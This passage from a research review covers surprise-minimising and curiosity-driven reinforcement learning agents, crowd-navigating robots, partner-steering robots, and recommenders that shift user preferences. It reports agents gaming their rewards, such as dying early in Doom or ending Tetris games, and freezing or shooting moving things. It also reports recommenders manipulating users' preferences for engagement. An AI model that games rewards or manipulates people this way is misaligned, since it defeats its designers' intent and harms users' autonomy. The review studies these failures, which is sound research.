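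The experiment closest to the shelter example was set in a haunted house. Enemies chased the agent through a maze but couldn't enter a safe room on the far side. The doors were in different places each time. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room, but it did when it also received a bonus for visiting rarely visited places. With the bonus, it experienced more surprise early in the episode, while it searched for the doors, and much less afterwards, so SMiRL's reward can make a long search worthwhile.

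SMiRL agents also found an unwanted way to avoid surprise. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible, because a new episode put them back in a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower to end the game. The reward in Tetris, log p, is never positive, so a shorter episode also accumulates fewer penalties. The researchers changed the game so that a loss cleared the board without ending the episode, and the density model kept its record of the earlier frames. Good play in both games therefore depended on the designers removing an easier solution.

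Adding SMiRL's reward to the ordinary task reward sped up learning in a walking task and in the harder Doom task, where falls and injuries are also surprising. Designers can also choose what the agent finds familiar. When Berseth and colleagues filled the memory with a picture of a checkerboard pattern on a Tetris board, the agent arranged its pieces to imitate it.

### Static and unstable worlds

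Berseth and colleagues distinguish static environments from unstable ones. In a static environment, little happens unless the agent causes it, so an agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing. In an unstable one, disorder grows by itself, and the agent has to act to hold it back. They argue that the real world is mostly unstable.

To measure the difference, they compared the entropy of the states reached by a random agent, a curious agent (RND) and a SMiRL agent:

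gap = (curious − random) + (SMiRL − random)

A strongly negative gap means that random behaviour already produces nearly as much disorder as curiosity does, while SMiRL can reduce it a lot. These are some of their results, averaged over three seeds:

| Game | Random | Curious | SMiRL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | +4.3 |
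| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | +14.3 |

Most of the Atari games that curiosity researchers use lack a clearly negative gap, and Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in them. But a designer can't use the gap to predict whether SMiRL will work, because calculating it requires a trained SMiRL agent.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise may not make it cautious, even in an unstable world with a dangerous pursuer. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) studied eight mice in an arena where a robot chased them and puffed air at them, and trained agents in a simulation of the same arena. The mice waited near the entrance in 27.7% of runs, but an ordinary agent never did. Adding a SMiRL-style reward changed the agent's routes slightly but did not make it wait.

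This is weak evidence against SMiRL because Han and colleagues replaced its density model with the error of a model that predicts the next state. Also, their printed reward formula is −log p, which would reward the agent for surprise, although their text describes a penalty.

Their own method produced waiting in 32.4% of runs. It made the penalty for being caught 200 times as large and lowered value estimates in states where the estimates varied widely between actions. This variance reflects how much the choice of action matters, not how much outcomes vary. It is high near the predator and would be zero in a state where every action was equally bad.

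### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curious agents have nearly the opposite reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents according to how surprising each new observation was, given the previous observation and the action. In practice, the reward was the squared error in predicting a compressed version of the next image. They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games.

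With one method of compression, the curious agents scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. A player who dies goes back to the start of the game, which a curious agent has seen many times and can predict well. The restart therefore acted as a punishment, and the agent learned to stay alive, whereas the same restart attracted SMiRL agents. When curious agents controlled both players in Pong, they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game's software malfunctioned.

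Rewarding an agent for surprise leads to the noisy-TV problem, because even an agent with a perfect model earns an average reward equal to the entropy of the result. Suppose a button switches a television to one of 30 channels at random. Each press earns a reward of ln 30, or 3.4 nats, however often the agent has pressed the button, while the reward for exploring a corridor shrinks as the agent learns what the corridor looks like.

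Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest room. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, but with curiosity added they usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with long enough training.

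*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that prediction-based rewards still favour keeping a random display active as the agent becomes more patient (as its discount factor approaches 1), even when the agent knows the display's probabilities and learns nothing from it.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first proposed solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. He suggested rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Once an agent knows the odds of a random event, its error stops falling and it gets no more reward from the event. Another approach has the agent predict only features that help identify its own actions, which filters out noise it can't influence. This fails when the agent has a remote control, as in the maze, because its own action then causes the noise. According to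 *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), training a compressed representation that makes surprise-based exploration robust to noise is still an open problem.

### Agents with both drives

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, give a formula that explains both failures. Suppose an agent moves among rooms, and no two rooms ever look alike. Then

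entropy of observations = entropy of rooms visited + average noise within the rooms

An agent that maximises the left-hand side spends time in each room in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise in that room. With three quiet rooms (h = 0) and one noisy room (h = 3), it spends 87% of its time in the noisy one. An agent that minimises the same quantity spends all its time in the single quietest room, so neither agent explores properly.

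Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to have two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earns log p for each observation during its turn, as in SMiRL, and the Explore policy earns the negative of Control's total. Explore does better by constantly finding new places, because leaving the agent in a noisy room doesn't help if Control can walk to a quiet one. They prove that the agent then comes within one turn's walk of every state. The proof assumes that Control can get from any state to one with minimal noise in exactly one turn, which many environments don't allow.

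In a test with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the two-policy agent visited all four during training. The lights distracted RND, and SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The two policies learned in response to each other. Control first learned to walk to a dark room, Explore learned to walk back to the lights, and Control then learned to lock the door between the dark room and the lights. With five seeds per game, the two-policy agent outscored four other methods in three of four Atari games, although it was trained without access to the score.

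Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. The choice is a bandit problem, in which the payoff for an episode is

|H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H_random is the entropy for a random agent. If a random agent has an entropy of 50, seeking surprise raises it to 55 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 30, the payoffs are 0.1 and 0.4. The agent therefore learns to avoid surprise, because that is where it has more influence.

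The experiments used five random seeds, in a maze and in a field of randomly moving butterflies. The agent that always avoided surprise stood still in the maze but caught the butterflies, which stopped their movement. The agent that always sought surprise found the maze's exit and left the butterflies alone. The adaptive agent also found the exit, and in a large field it caught more than half the butterflies.

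In a small field, however, the adaptive agent learned to dodge the butterflies. The payoff measures how much the agent changes the amount of disorder, whether or not the change is useful. Random wandering catches most of the butterflies in a small field, so an agent can change the disorder as much by avoiding them as by catching the rest.

Results for surprise avoidance also depend on how researchers implement it. In Fickinger and colleagues' tests, SMiRL did best in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, but Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-avoiding agent scored zero in the same game.

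PRIME, the method from *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, doesn't need to switch. Its reward for learning fades as the agent learns, which leaves only its penalty for randomness. The table compares methods on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 seeds for each trained agent:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
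|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND (curiosity) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did well at both tasks, but so did RND, which has no aversion to noise. PRIME's catches also seem to come from its curiosity. It counts its visits to each situation, and a situation includes the number of butterflies left, so each catch leads to something new. In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell to 4% by the end of training, because an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to go to the exit.

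Other researchers pair curiosity with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it observes next. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) finds that agents with both drives generally match or outperform agents with only one. Empowerment alone led to poor exploration but became more useful in random environments.

### What these agents do to other moving things

SMiRL agents can reduce surprise by avoiding a moving object or by stopping it. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines what determines which method an agent uses when it can see only part of its surroundings.

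Suppose a particle moves at random among ten cells, and the agent can hide in an empty room, watch the particle or freeze it. Three different quantities could count as disorder, here in nats:

| What the agent does | Surprise of what it sees | Uncertainty about where the particle is | Spread of the particle's positions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Watches | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
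| Freezes the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can minimise the first quantity by hiding the particle or freezing it, and hiding takes less work. It can minimise the second by watching the particle or freezing it. To minimise the third, it must freeze the particle. Even motion in a perfectly predictable circle would increase the third quantity, so an agent that minimises it prefers stillness as well as predictability.

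Rhinehart and colleagues built an agent, called IC2, that aims at the third quantity. A neural network maintains a belief about the whole environment, including the parts that are out of view, and the reward is

−KL[current belief ‖ average belief so far in the episode]

The agent loses reward when its current belief differs from its usual one. Its belief keeps changing while it watches a moving particle but stays the same if the particle is frozen. An agent whose belief always stayed equally vague would also lose no reward, so the reward alone doesn't fully explain why the trained agents searched for particles.

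In a world with an empty room and a room of moving particles, the IC2 agent sought out the particles and froze them. An agent trained with SMiRL on what it could see often avoided the particles by staying in the empty room. A third agent, rewarded for gaining information about its surroundings, found the particles and watched them without stopping them.

The same pattern appeared in two 3D environments. In a version of Doom where monsters approach from all sides, IC2 kept turning and shooting them. A related agent whose reward did not encourage exploration shot the first monsters it saw, then kept looking at the area it had cleared. The information-seeking agent kept a nearby monster in view because the monster's movements were hard to predict.

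In a room with a bouncing box, IC2 usually froze the box. An agent with an added reward for information instead pinned the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing slightly. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement provided information. They tested each method in 150 runs, but these came from only three training seeds, so small differences between similar methods may not be reliable. The difference between hiding and taking control is more convincing because it appeared in all three environments.

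Surprise-avoiding agents behaved in similarly varied ways in the other experiments. SMiRL dodged fireballs in Doom and fled from the enemies in the haunted house. In the Atari game Assault, it hid on the left of the screen but also shot ships well, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects. An agent's behaviour depended on which actions it had and whether it could lower its surprise by looking away. Agents that sought surprise generally kept things moving, as with the free butterflies and the endless Pong rallies.

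None of these agents was rewarded for harming anything. They shot or froze objects because this made the world more predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this kind of reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Such an agent might also learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more. Their experiments couldn't test that exception, because the particles, the box and the monsters couldn't cooperate.

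## Robots and software agents that work beside people

People, unlike particles and boxes, can step aside for an agent, learn its habits or give up on it. An agent that shares a building or a task with people can deal with their unpredictability by keeping away from them, steering them into behaviour that is easier to handle, or learning to work with many kinds of people.

### Why people are hard to learn about

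In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) write that robots struggle to predict people because human behaviour is partly random, people's preferences differ, and there is little data on how people move around robots.

People also change their behavior in response to the agent. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down to calm the traffic behind it. At first, a driver behind it slows down too. If the driver saw no reason to slow down, they overtake the car the next time they meet, and what the car learned from the first meeting no longer applies.

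Real people also supply far fewer samples than simulations do. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), a robot practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated people but only 30 with each real person. If the reward from a round has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the average is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.18 after 30. Even the error of 0.18 assumes that the person doesn't change. If they do, the agent needs a fixed step size to keep up, so its error never falls to zero.

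### Robots that freeze in crowds

A simple navigation program predicts where each pedestrian will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. If its estimate of a pedestrian's speed could be off by 0.5 metres per second, its prediction of their position could be off by 0.5 metres after one second and 2 metres after four. In a crowd, the areas where pedestrians might be soon overlap and cover the whole floor. The robot finds no safe path, so it stops or makes a long, unnecessary detour. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010.

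Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that better predictions aren't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk can't find a gap if people are walking toward it shoulder to shoulder. As more people enter a fixed space, their paths fill it, and the best remaining route keeps getting worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem.

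The real mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed, when people in crowds make room for one another. Trautman therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the individual paths, multiplied by a further factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets how much room they need, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 if they collide, 0.40 if they are 0.5 metres apart and 0.99 if they are 1.5 metres apart.

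Suppose two people are walking 0.6 metres apart and the robot is heading for the point midway between them. If they stay on course, each will pass 0.3 metres from the robot. Suppose also that each person, considered alone, is 0.61 times as likely to move 0.3 metres outward as to stay on course. Including the factors for all three pairs makes it about six times as likely that both people move apart as that both stay on course. The robot therefore predicts a gap and heads for it. If the people stay on course, the robot revises its prediction as it observes them and goes around them.

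In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues ran a wheeled robot 488 times in a university cafeteria, where it tried to cross 6 metres of floor among people getting lunch. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision.

A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its runs. It often crept along the walls because it couldn't find a way through the crowd. A planner with the joint model was unsafe in 28% of its runs, and also predicting which food counter each person was heading for reduced this to 19%. Modelling cooperation therefore reduced unsafe runs more than predicting where people were going. A third kind of planner, which moved straight ahead only when this was safe, had no unsafe runs but stopped completely at densities above 0.55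 people per square metre.

The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. The joint model became unsafe above 0.8 people per square metre.

A frozen robot stops because its model leaves out how people respond to it, although it can look as if it prefers quiet places. More data on how people walk when no robot is present wouldn't correct the model. A robot that learns from its own experience could also keep avoiding crowds, as in the hot stove effect, because while it stays away it never sees people make room for it.

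Stopping can also be the right choice. Suppose a robot gains 1 for arriving and loses 20 for a collision. It should wait if the chance of a collision is above 5%. If the true chance is only 1% because people would step aside, setting off is worth 0.8. But a robot that estimates the chance at 10% values setting off at −1, so it waits.

### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods freeze less often, but some of them collide more. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot in a simulated 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21. The robot reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but did so without a collision in only 86%. A standard geometric method was very safe but often froze.

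Zhang and colleagues point out that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze. They added a penalty for coming too close to people, which gives the robot an earlier warning, and made it weaker in denser crowds so that it wouldn't outweigh the goal when many people were nearby. But the simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules, so the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with real people.

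Another method, *HiCrowd* (2026), has the robot follow the flow of pedestrians, using the predictable part of the crowd instead of avoiding the crowd altogether. The robot froze less often with this method than with any of the others tested, on both recorded and synthetic crowds.

But people don't always cooperate. In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse worked in pairs, building towers of blocks in a confined space while a robot drove between their tables. The robot used the same controller with five prediction methods, which ranged from ignoring people to assuming they would cooperate. Participants often didn't cooperate in return, and the method that assumed they would did no better than simpler ones. This differs from the cafeteria result, perhaps because people in a tight workspace have less room to move aside.

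The robot's efficiency often came at the expense of the participants' efficiency and comfort. A simulation in *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) shows how this can happen. When a robot drove straight across a crowded area without looking, the simulated people did most of the avoiding, which means a robot can have few collisions because others keep out of its way. When the robot followed the same avoidance rule as the people, it took on about a third of the responsibility.

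People may even prefer a robot that freezes. *Look Further* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated a robot most polite and most trustworthy when it stopped, and worst when it passed quickly. A robot trained on such ratings might learn to stop whenever someone approached, even if its value estimates were accurate.

Most of this research still takes place in simulations and laboratories, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026). One exception is *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), which tested a learned policy in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall. People at the gym often blocked the robot's path, and it turned to let them pass. In the mall, it completed a 109-metre trip. These demonstrations show that a robot with a learned policy can move among uncooperative people, but they do not show how often it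 fails.

### Agents that steer their partners

An agent can also influence what its partner does. Xie and colleagues developed a method for this called LILI (learning and influencing latent intent). A robot plays many short rounds with the same partner, who uses one strategy per round and may change it afterwards in response to the robot. The robot can't observe the strategy directly, so it learns in three steps:

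1. A neural network reads the robot's record of the last round and summarises the partner's next strategy as a short list of numbers.
2. A second network uses this list to predict what will happen in the next round. Both networks train on the accuracy of these predictions.
3. The robot's policy uses the list to choose actions, and trains on the total reward over many rounds.

Because rewards from later rounds also count, the robot can learn to influence its partner without a separate reward for influence. In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the robot finished a round inside the circle and one step counterclockwise if it finished outside. A version that considered only the current round chased the target around the circle. LILI learned to stop short of the target or overshoot it, which kept the target moving back and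 forth near the robot's starting point.

In a game of air hockey between two robot arms, the striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. When the blocking robot was trained with a method called LILI, it blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for an ordinary reinforcement learning method. The LILI robot received a bonus for blocking on the left, and it led the striker to aim there 41% of the time. The maximum was about 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

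LILI's partners kept changing their behaviour, so the robot was steering them toward profitable strategies, not predictable ones. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, added an explicit reward for predictability. Their method, SILI (stable influencing of latent intent), uses

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × change in the partner's strategy

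The weight β lies between 0 and 1. In most tests, the change counted as 1 if the partner's predicted strategy differed from the previous one and 0 otherwise. A partner with a fixed strategy is easier to learn about, so the robot should do better at the task.

A SMiRL agent can earn high reward with a partner who switches unpredictably between two strategies, as long as both are familiar, whereas SILI penalises every switch. Wang and colleagues found that SMiRL often failed to stabilise the partner.

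The tests of SILI covered seven simulated tasks, including four versions of the circle game. In a driving task, a slow driver would cut in front of the robot's car unless the car had passed on the left early enough in the previous round. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, a speaker used a code to tell the agent where to go. The code could change, but the speaker kept it the same if the agent came close. The agent learned to make this detour and then learned the code. Overall, SILI scored about as well as an agent that could see its partner's strategy, and it scored higher in the speaker task.

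The stability reward can also distract from the task. In a circle game with three targets, task reward was highest when β was between about 0.4 and 0.8. Below this range, the agent didn't learn to stabilise its partner, and above it, the agent neglected the task. Wang and colleagues point out that stabilising doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the long run if the stable strategy is at least as good for the agent as any other. This was true of most of their tasks.

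Suppose instead that an agent earns a task reward of 0.6 per round with a partner who never changes, and 1 by perfectly following a partner who changes every round. With β = 0.5, the total reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with the unchanging partner and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0 with the changing one. SILI's reward therefore favors the unchanging partner, even though the agent loses 0.4 of task reward per round, and the same is true for any β above about 0.29. As with the dark-room bias, more data wouldn't remove this preference.

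### Steering real people

These methods had trouble with people. Xie and colleagues had planned to test LILI against human players, but it had learned to block shots with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when people's shots were imperfect. So they instead tested a version that predicted its opponent's behavior without trying to influence it. Against one expert, this version blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the ordinary method.

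Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, identified a more general problem with LILI and SILI, which assume that every partner responds to the robot according to the same rule. RILI (robustly influencing latent intent) infers from several past rounds which rule the current partner is following, and it trains with partners who switch rules without warning. With a new partner, it keeps the behaviours it has already learned, updates its model of the partner and chooses the behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

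Parekh and colleagues ran a study with 18 participants in which a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table and each participant built a tower from them. The robot received more reward the closer the tower was to a target that only the robot was given. It could influence the tower by placing some blocks closer to the person than others. The researchers asked participants to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in, because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise.

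Within 35 rounds, RILI learned to get people to build the target towers. This included people who built from the ends in, a rule that wasn't in its training. SILI's rewards kept fluctuating. It often placed all four blocks at about the same distance, so people built more or less random towers. But only about three people tried each combination of method and building rule, and the two methods differ in more than the stability reward. The study therefore doesn't show that rewarding stability caused SILI's failure.

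Parekh and Losey then tested RILI in a virtual game of tag. Over 15,000 rounds, 22 people chose where to hide on a circle, and an agent with no previous experience tried to catch them. RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI did. By the last 1,000 rounds, people playing against RILI were hiding more often in the half of the circle nearest its starting point, where it could reach them more easily. The agent influenced them through its task reward alone, even though they were trying to avoid it.

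### Learning from varied partners

RILI combines steering with training an agent with many kinds of partner, so that it learns how people vary. Researchers have often tested this kind of training in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that agents trained with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people, because each had learned to rely on a partner who did exactly what it would have done. Agents that trained with a model of human play generally worked better with people.

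Agents may not need human data to learn to work with people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a range of artificial partners, including early, unskilled versions of each. It worked better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves did, and people preferred it.

Parekh and Losey used the same idea for a second tower-building task. The robot practised with three types of simulated person, who either copied, avoided or ignored its last choice of block. In a separate simulation, they trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners and tested it with 1,000 others of the same general kind. It did better the more partners it had trained with.

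Such training can correct an agent's mistaken expectations of people, but it doesn't make their behaviour less variable. If the agent can choose its partner, it may still avoid people because of the way it learns.

### Choosing between a person and a program

Suppose a software agent writes reports and can send each draft to a scripted checker or a human colleague. The checker's help is always worth 0. The colleague's help is worth +1 if they catch a mistake the script would miss and −1 if a late reply delays the work, and the two outcomes are equally likely. This is the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, so an ε-greedy agent whose exploration rate falls as 1/t will eventually send almost every draft to the checker.

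Suppose the agent sends its first draft to the colleague and gets −1. With fading exploration, the agent then randomly sends the colleague about 3 more drafts by round 1,000 and between 5 and 6 by round 100,000. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, it would send 50 and 5,000. The chance that the colleague's total has never climbed back to 0 is 38% after 3 more drafts and 11% after 50. Fading exploration therefore makes one late reply much more likely to shape the agent's choices for a long time.

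Avoiding the colleague early does more harm because the colleague can learn. Suppose that after ten drafts they understand the agent's habits, and their help is then worth +1 three times out of four, for an average of 0.5. As in the earlier test, about 75% of agents that don't explore would have given up on the colleague by then and would never discover that the colleague becomes the better choice.

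A larger team changes the early rounds. After trying each of nine colleagues once, the agent will almost certainly prefer one of them to the checker because of the optimizer's curse. But if everyone's help is worth 0 on average, the agent's estimate for each favourite eventually drops below its estimate for the checker, and an agent whose exploration fades still ends up using the checker.

Records of other people's work can make such mistakes rarer. Suppose a colleague's help is worth 0.1 on average. After one draft, the agent has a 45% chance of wrongly ranking the colleague below the checker. With records of 1,000 drafts reviewed by similar people, the chance is below 0.1%. This works only if the new colleague resembles the people in the records.

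This example does not depend on the partner being human. If the script crashed unpredictably and the colleague were steady, the agent would come to prefer the colleague. The agent also would not avoid a colleague who worded every reply differently but was always equally helpful, because it learns only from the rewards.

The experiments with LILI, SILI and RILI don't show whether agents come to prefer machines, because the researchers chose the partners. A direct test would let an agent choose among steady and variable people and steady and variable programs, all with equal mean rewards. If estimation error from variable rewards is the cause, the agent should avoid the variable programs as much as the variable people. If it prefers a steady program to an equally steady person, there must be another cause, such as a reward for accurate predictions. Keeping the mean rewards equal would be the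 hardest part, because the people would get better at working with the agent during the experiment.

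## Systems that make decisions about the people they predict

A bank or a video platform also learns from people, but it deals with far more of them than a robot does, and its own decisions determine whose behaviour it sees. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a platform doesn't find out whether viewers would have enjoyed the videos it never showed them. Such a system could narrow people's choices because it collects too little data about unusual cases, which better data could fix. It could also narrow them because it earns more reward when people are easier to predict, and better data wouldn't remove that incentive.

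### Lending to the people who look safe

Haupt and Narayanan apply to credit their theorem that ε-greedy learners drift toward riskless options. They argue that minority borrowers in the United States often have widely varying credit scores, partly because they have had less access to good loans. A risk-averse algorithm might then reject them while approving other applicants who are no more likely to repay. Haupt and Narayanan give no data from lenders to support this argument.

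The argument has a gap, because a wide spread of credit scores within a group is not the same as variable payoffs. Suppose every borrower either repays in full or pays nothing, and the terms are the same for everyone. Two groups with the same repayment rate have the same outcome variance, so the bank has no reason under the theorem to prefer either.

Estimation error can still lead the bank to treat the groups differently if it has less data on one of them. Suppose the bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 9 from each default, and 92% of borrowers in both groups repay. Lending to either group then earns 0.2 per loan on average. The chance that a group looks unprofitable is about 1% if the bank has records of 1,000 loans to it, but 19% if it has records of only 10. If the bank stops lending to a group that looks unprofitable, it gets no new data to correct the mistake.

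The risk is much higher for a bank that starts with no records and stops lending to a group as soon as its total profit there is negative. It would eventually stop lending to 78% of such groups, even though lending to each is profitable.

In lending, Haupt and Narayanan's reweighting repair gives more weight to loans the bank made while its algorithm favoured rejection. Their optimism bonus makes the bank judge applicants favourably when it has little data about people like them. Both repairs require the bank to make loans it expects to be bad, and some of them will be. If the unfamiliar group's true repayment rate were 85%, then on average 100 test loans would lose 50 and 15 borrowers would default.

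### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Haupt and Narayanan make a similar argument about recommendation systems, which could suppress content that gets variable feedback. They expect most of that content to come from outside the mainstream, so platforms would become more uniform over time.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt also found growing uniformity, but from a different cause. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Some recommenders trained once, and others retrained at every step on all clicks so far, including those on their own recommendations.

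Such clicks are poor evidence of taste because people tend to click what they see first. In the simulation, a user multiplies each item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and clicks the item with the highest score. An item with an appeal of 0.5 in first place therefore beats an item with an appeal of 1 in third place, which scores 0.42. The recommender treats the click as a sign of what the user likes and recommends more of the same.

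Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. If two users each choose ten items and have five in common, they share 5 of 15 different items, an overlap of 0.33. The researchers compared the measured overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

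After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it kept rising above the ideal level for every method except random recommendations, and users were no better off. The users who got the least value from their choices generally had the largest excess overlap. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to correct for this feedback made users better off and their choices less uniform.

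This simulation didn't reward the recommenders for uniformity, so the effect was a by-product of sampling. Variable rewards didn't cause it, because an item's value to a given user never changed. The simulation therefore supports the worry that recommenders make people's choices more alike, but not Haupt and Narayanan's explanation of it.

### Do clicks reward predictable users?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He added that this could push people toward extreme views, because people with such views may click more predictably.

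A recommender can have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Suppose it shows one article per visit, about either politics or sport. One user wants politics on 90% of visits, and another wants each topic half the time. The recommender can't tell in advance which topic either will want, so it gets 0.9 clicks per visit from the first user and 0.5 from the second. It would gain 0.4 clicks per visit by making the second user more like the first.

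A recommender rewarded for clicks benefits from a user's predictability only while that user keeps clicking. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings it no reward. If the recommender were scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, that person would be the ideal user. The two objectives can therefore push a recommender in opposite directions.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the click version in a simulation. The simulated users gradually adapt their preferences to the content they expect to see, and they choose less randomly when their preferences are near either of two points. Given two items worth 1 and 0, a user picks the better one 73% of the time when their preferences are at one of these points and 98% of the time at the other. A recommender can therefore get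 more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward these points.

The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of choices. They also trained a version with a penalty for changing users' preferences. The last two columns of the table show the value of the same chosen items under the preferences users had at the start and under those they would have developed with random recommendations.

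| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by giving people things they would originally have slightly disliked. The myopic recommender also shifted people's preferences, though less. It was not rewarded for later choices, so a system can influence preferences even without an incentive to do so.

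If the penalty covered every change from people's initial preferences, the recommender would do best by keeping those preferences fixed, which would also make people predictable. Carroll and colleagues want to avoid this, so their penalty also compares people's preferences with what they would have become under random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that less random users produce more engagement. Their results show that reinforcement learning can find and exploit this incentive, but they don't show that real users' clicks create it.

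### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is "performative" if making it affects the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is

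PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

The parameters affect both the model's predictions and the data it is evaluated on, so changing them can lower the performative risk either by fitting the data better or by producing data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that result from its own use, which means retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all.

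They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same formulas can describe loans. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of strong and weak applicants. When it forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of strong applicants repay and 30% of weak ones do. Raising a group's forecast by one percentage point raises its repayment rate by 0.2 points, and lowering the forecast reduces the rate by the same amount. If the bank then forecasts 70% and 30%, the rates become 74% and 26%. With repeated retraining, the forecasts settle at 75% and 25%, where they match the actual repayment rates.

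The forecasts with the lowest error are more extreme. The table gives the figures for strong applicants:

| Forecast | Share who repay | Variance of the outcome | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no distinction) | 70% | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.179 | 0.183 |

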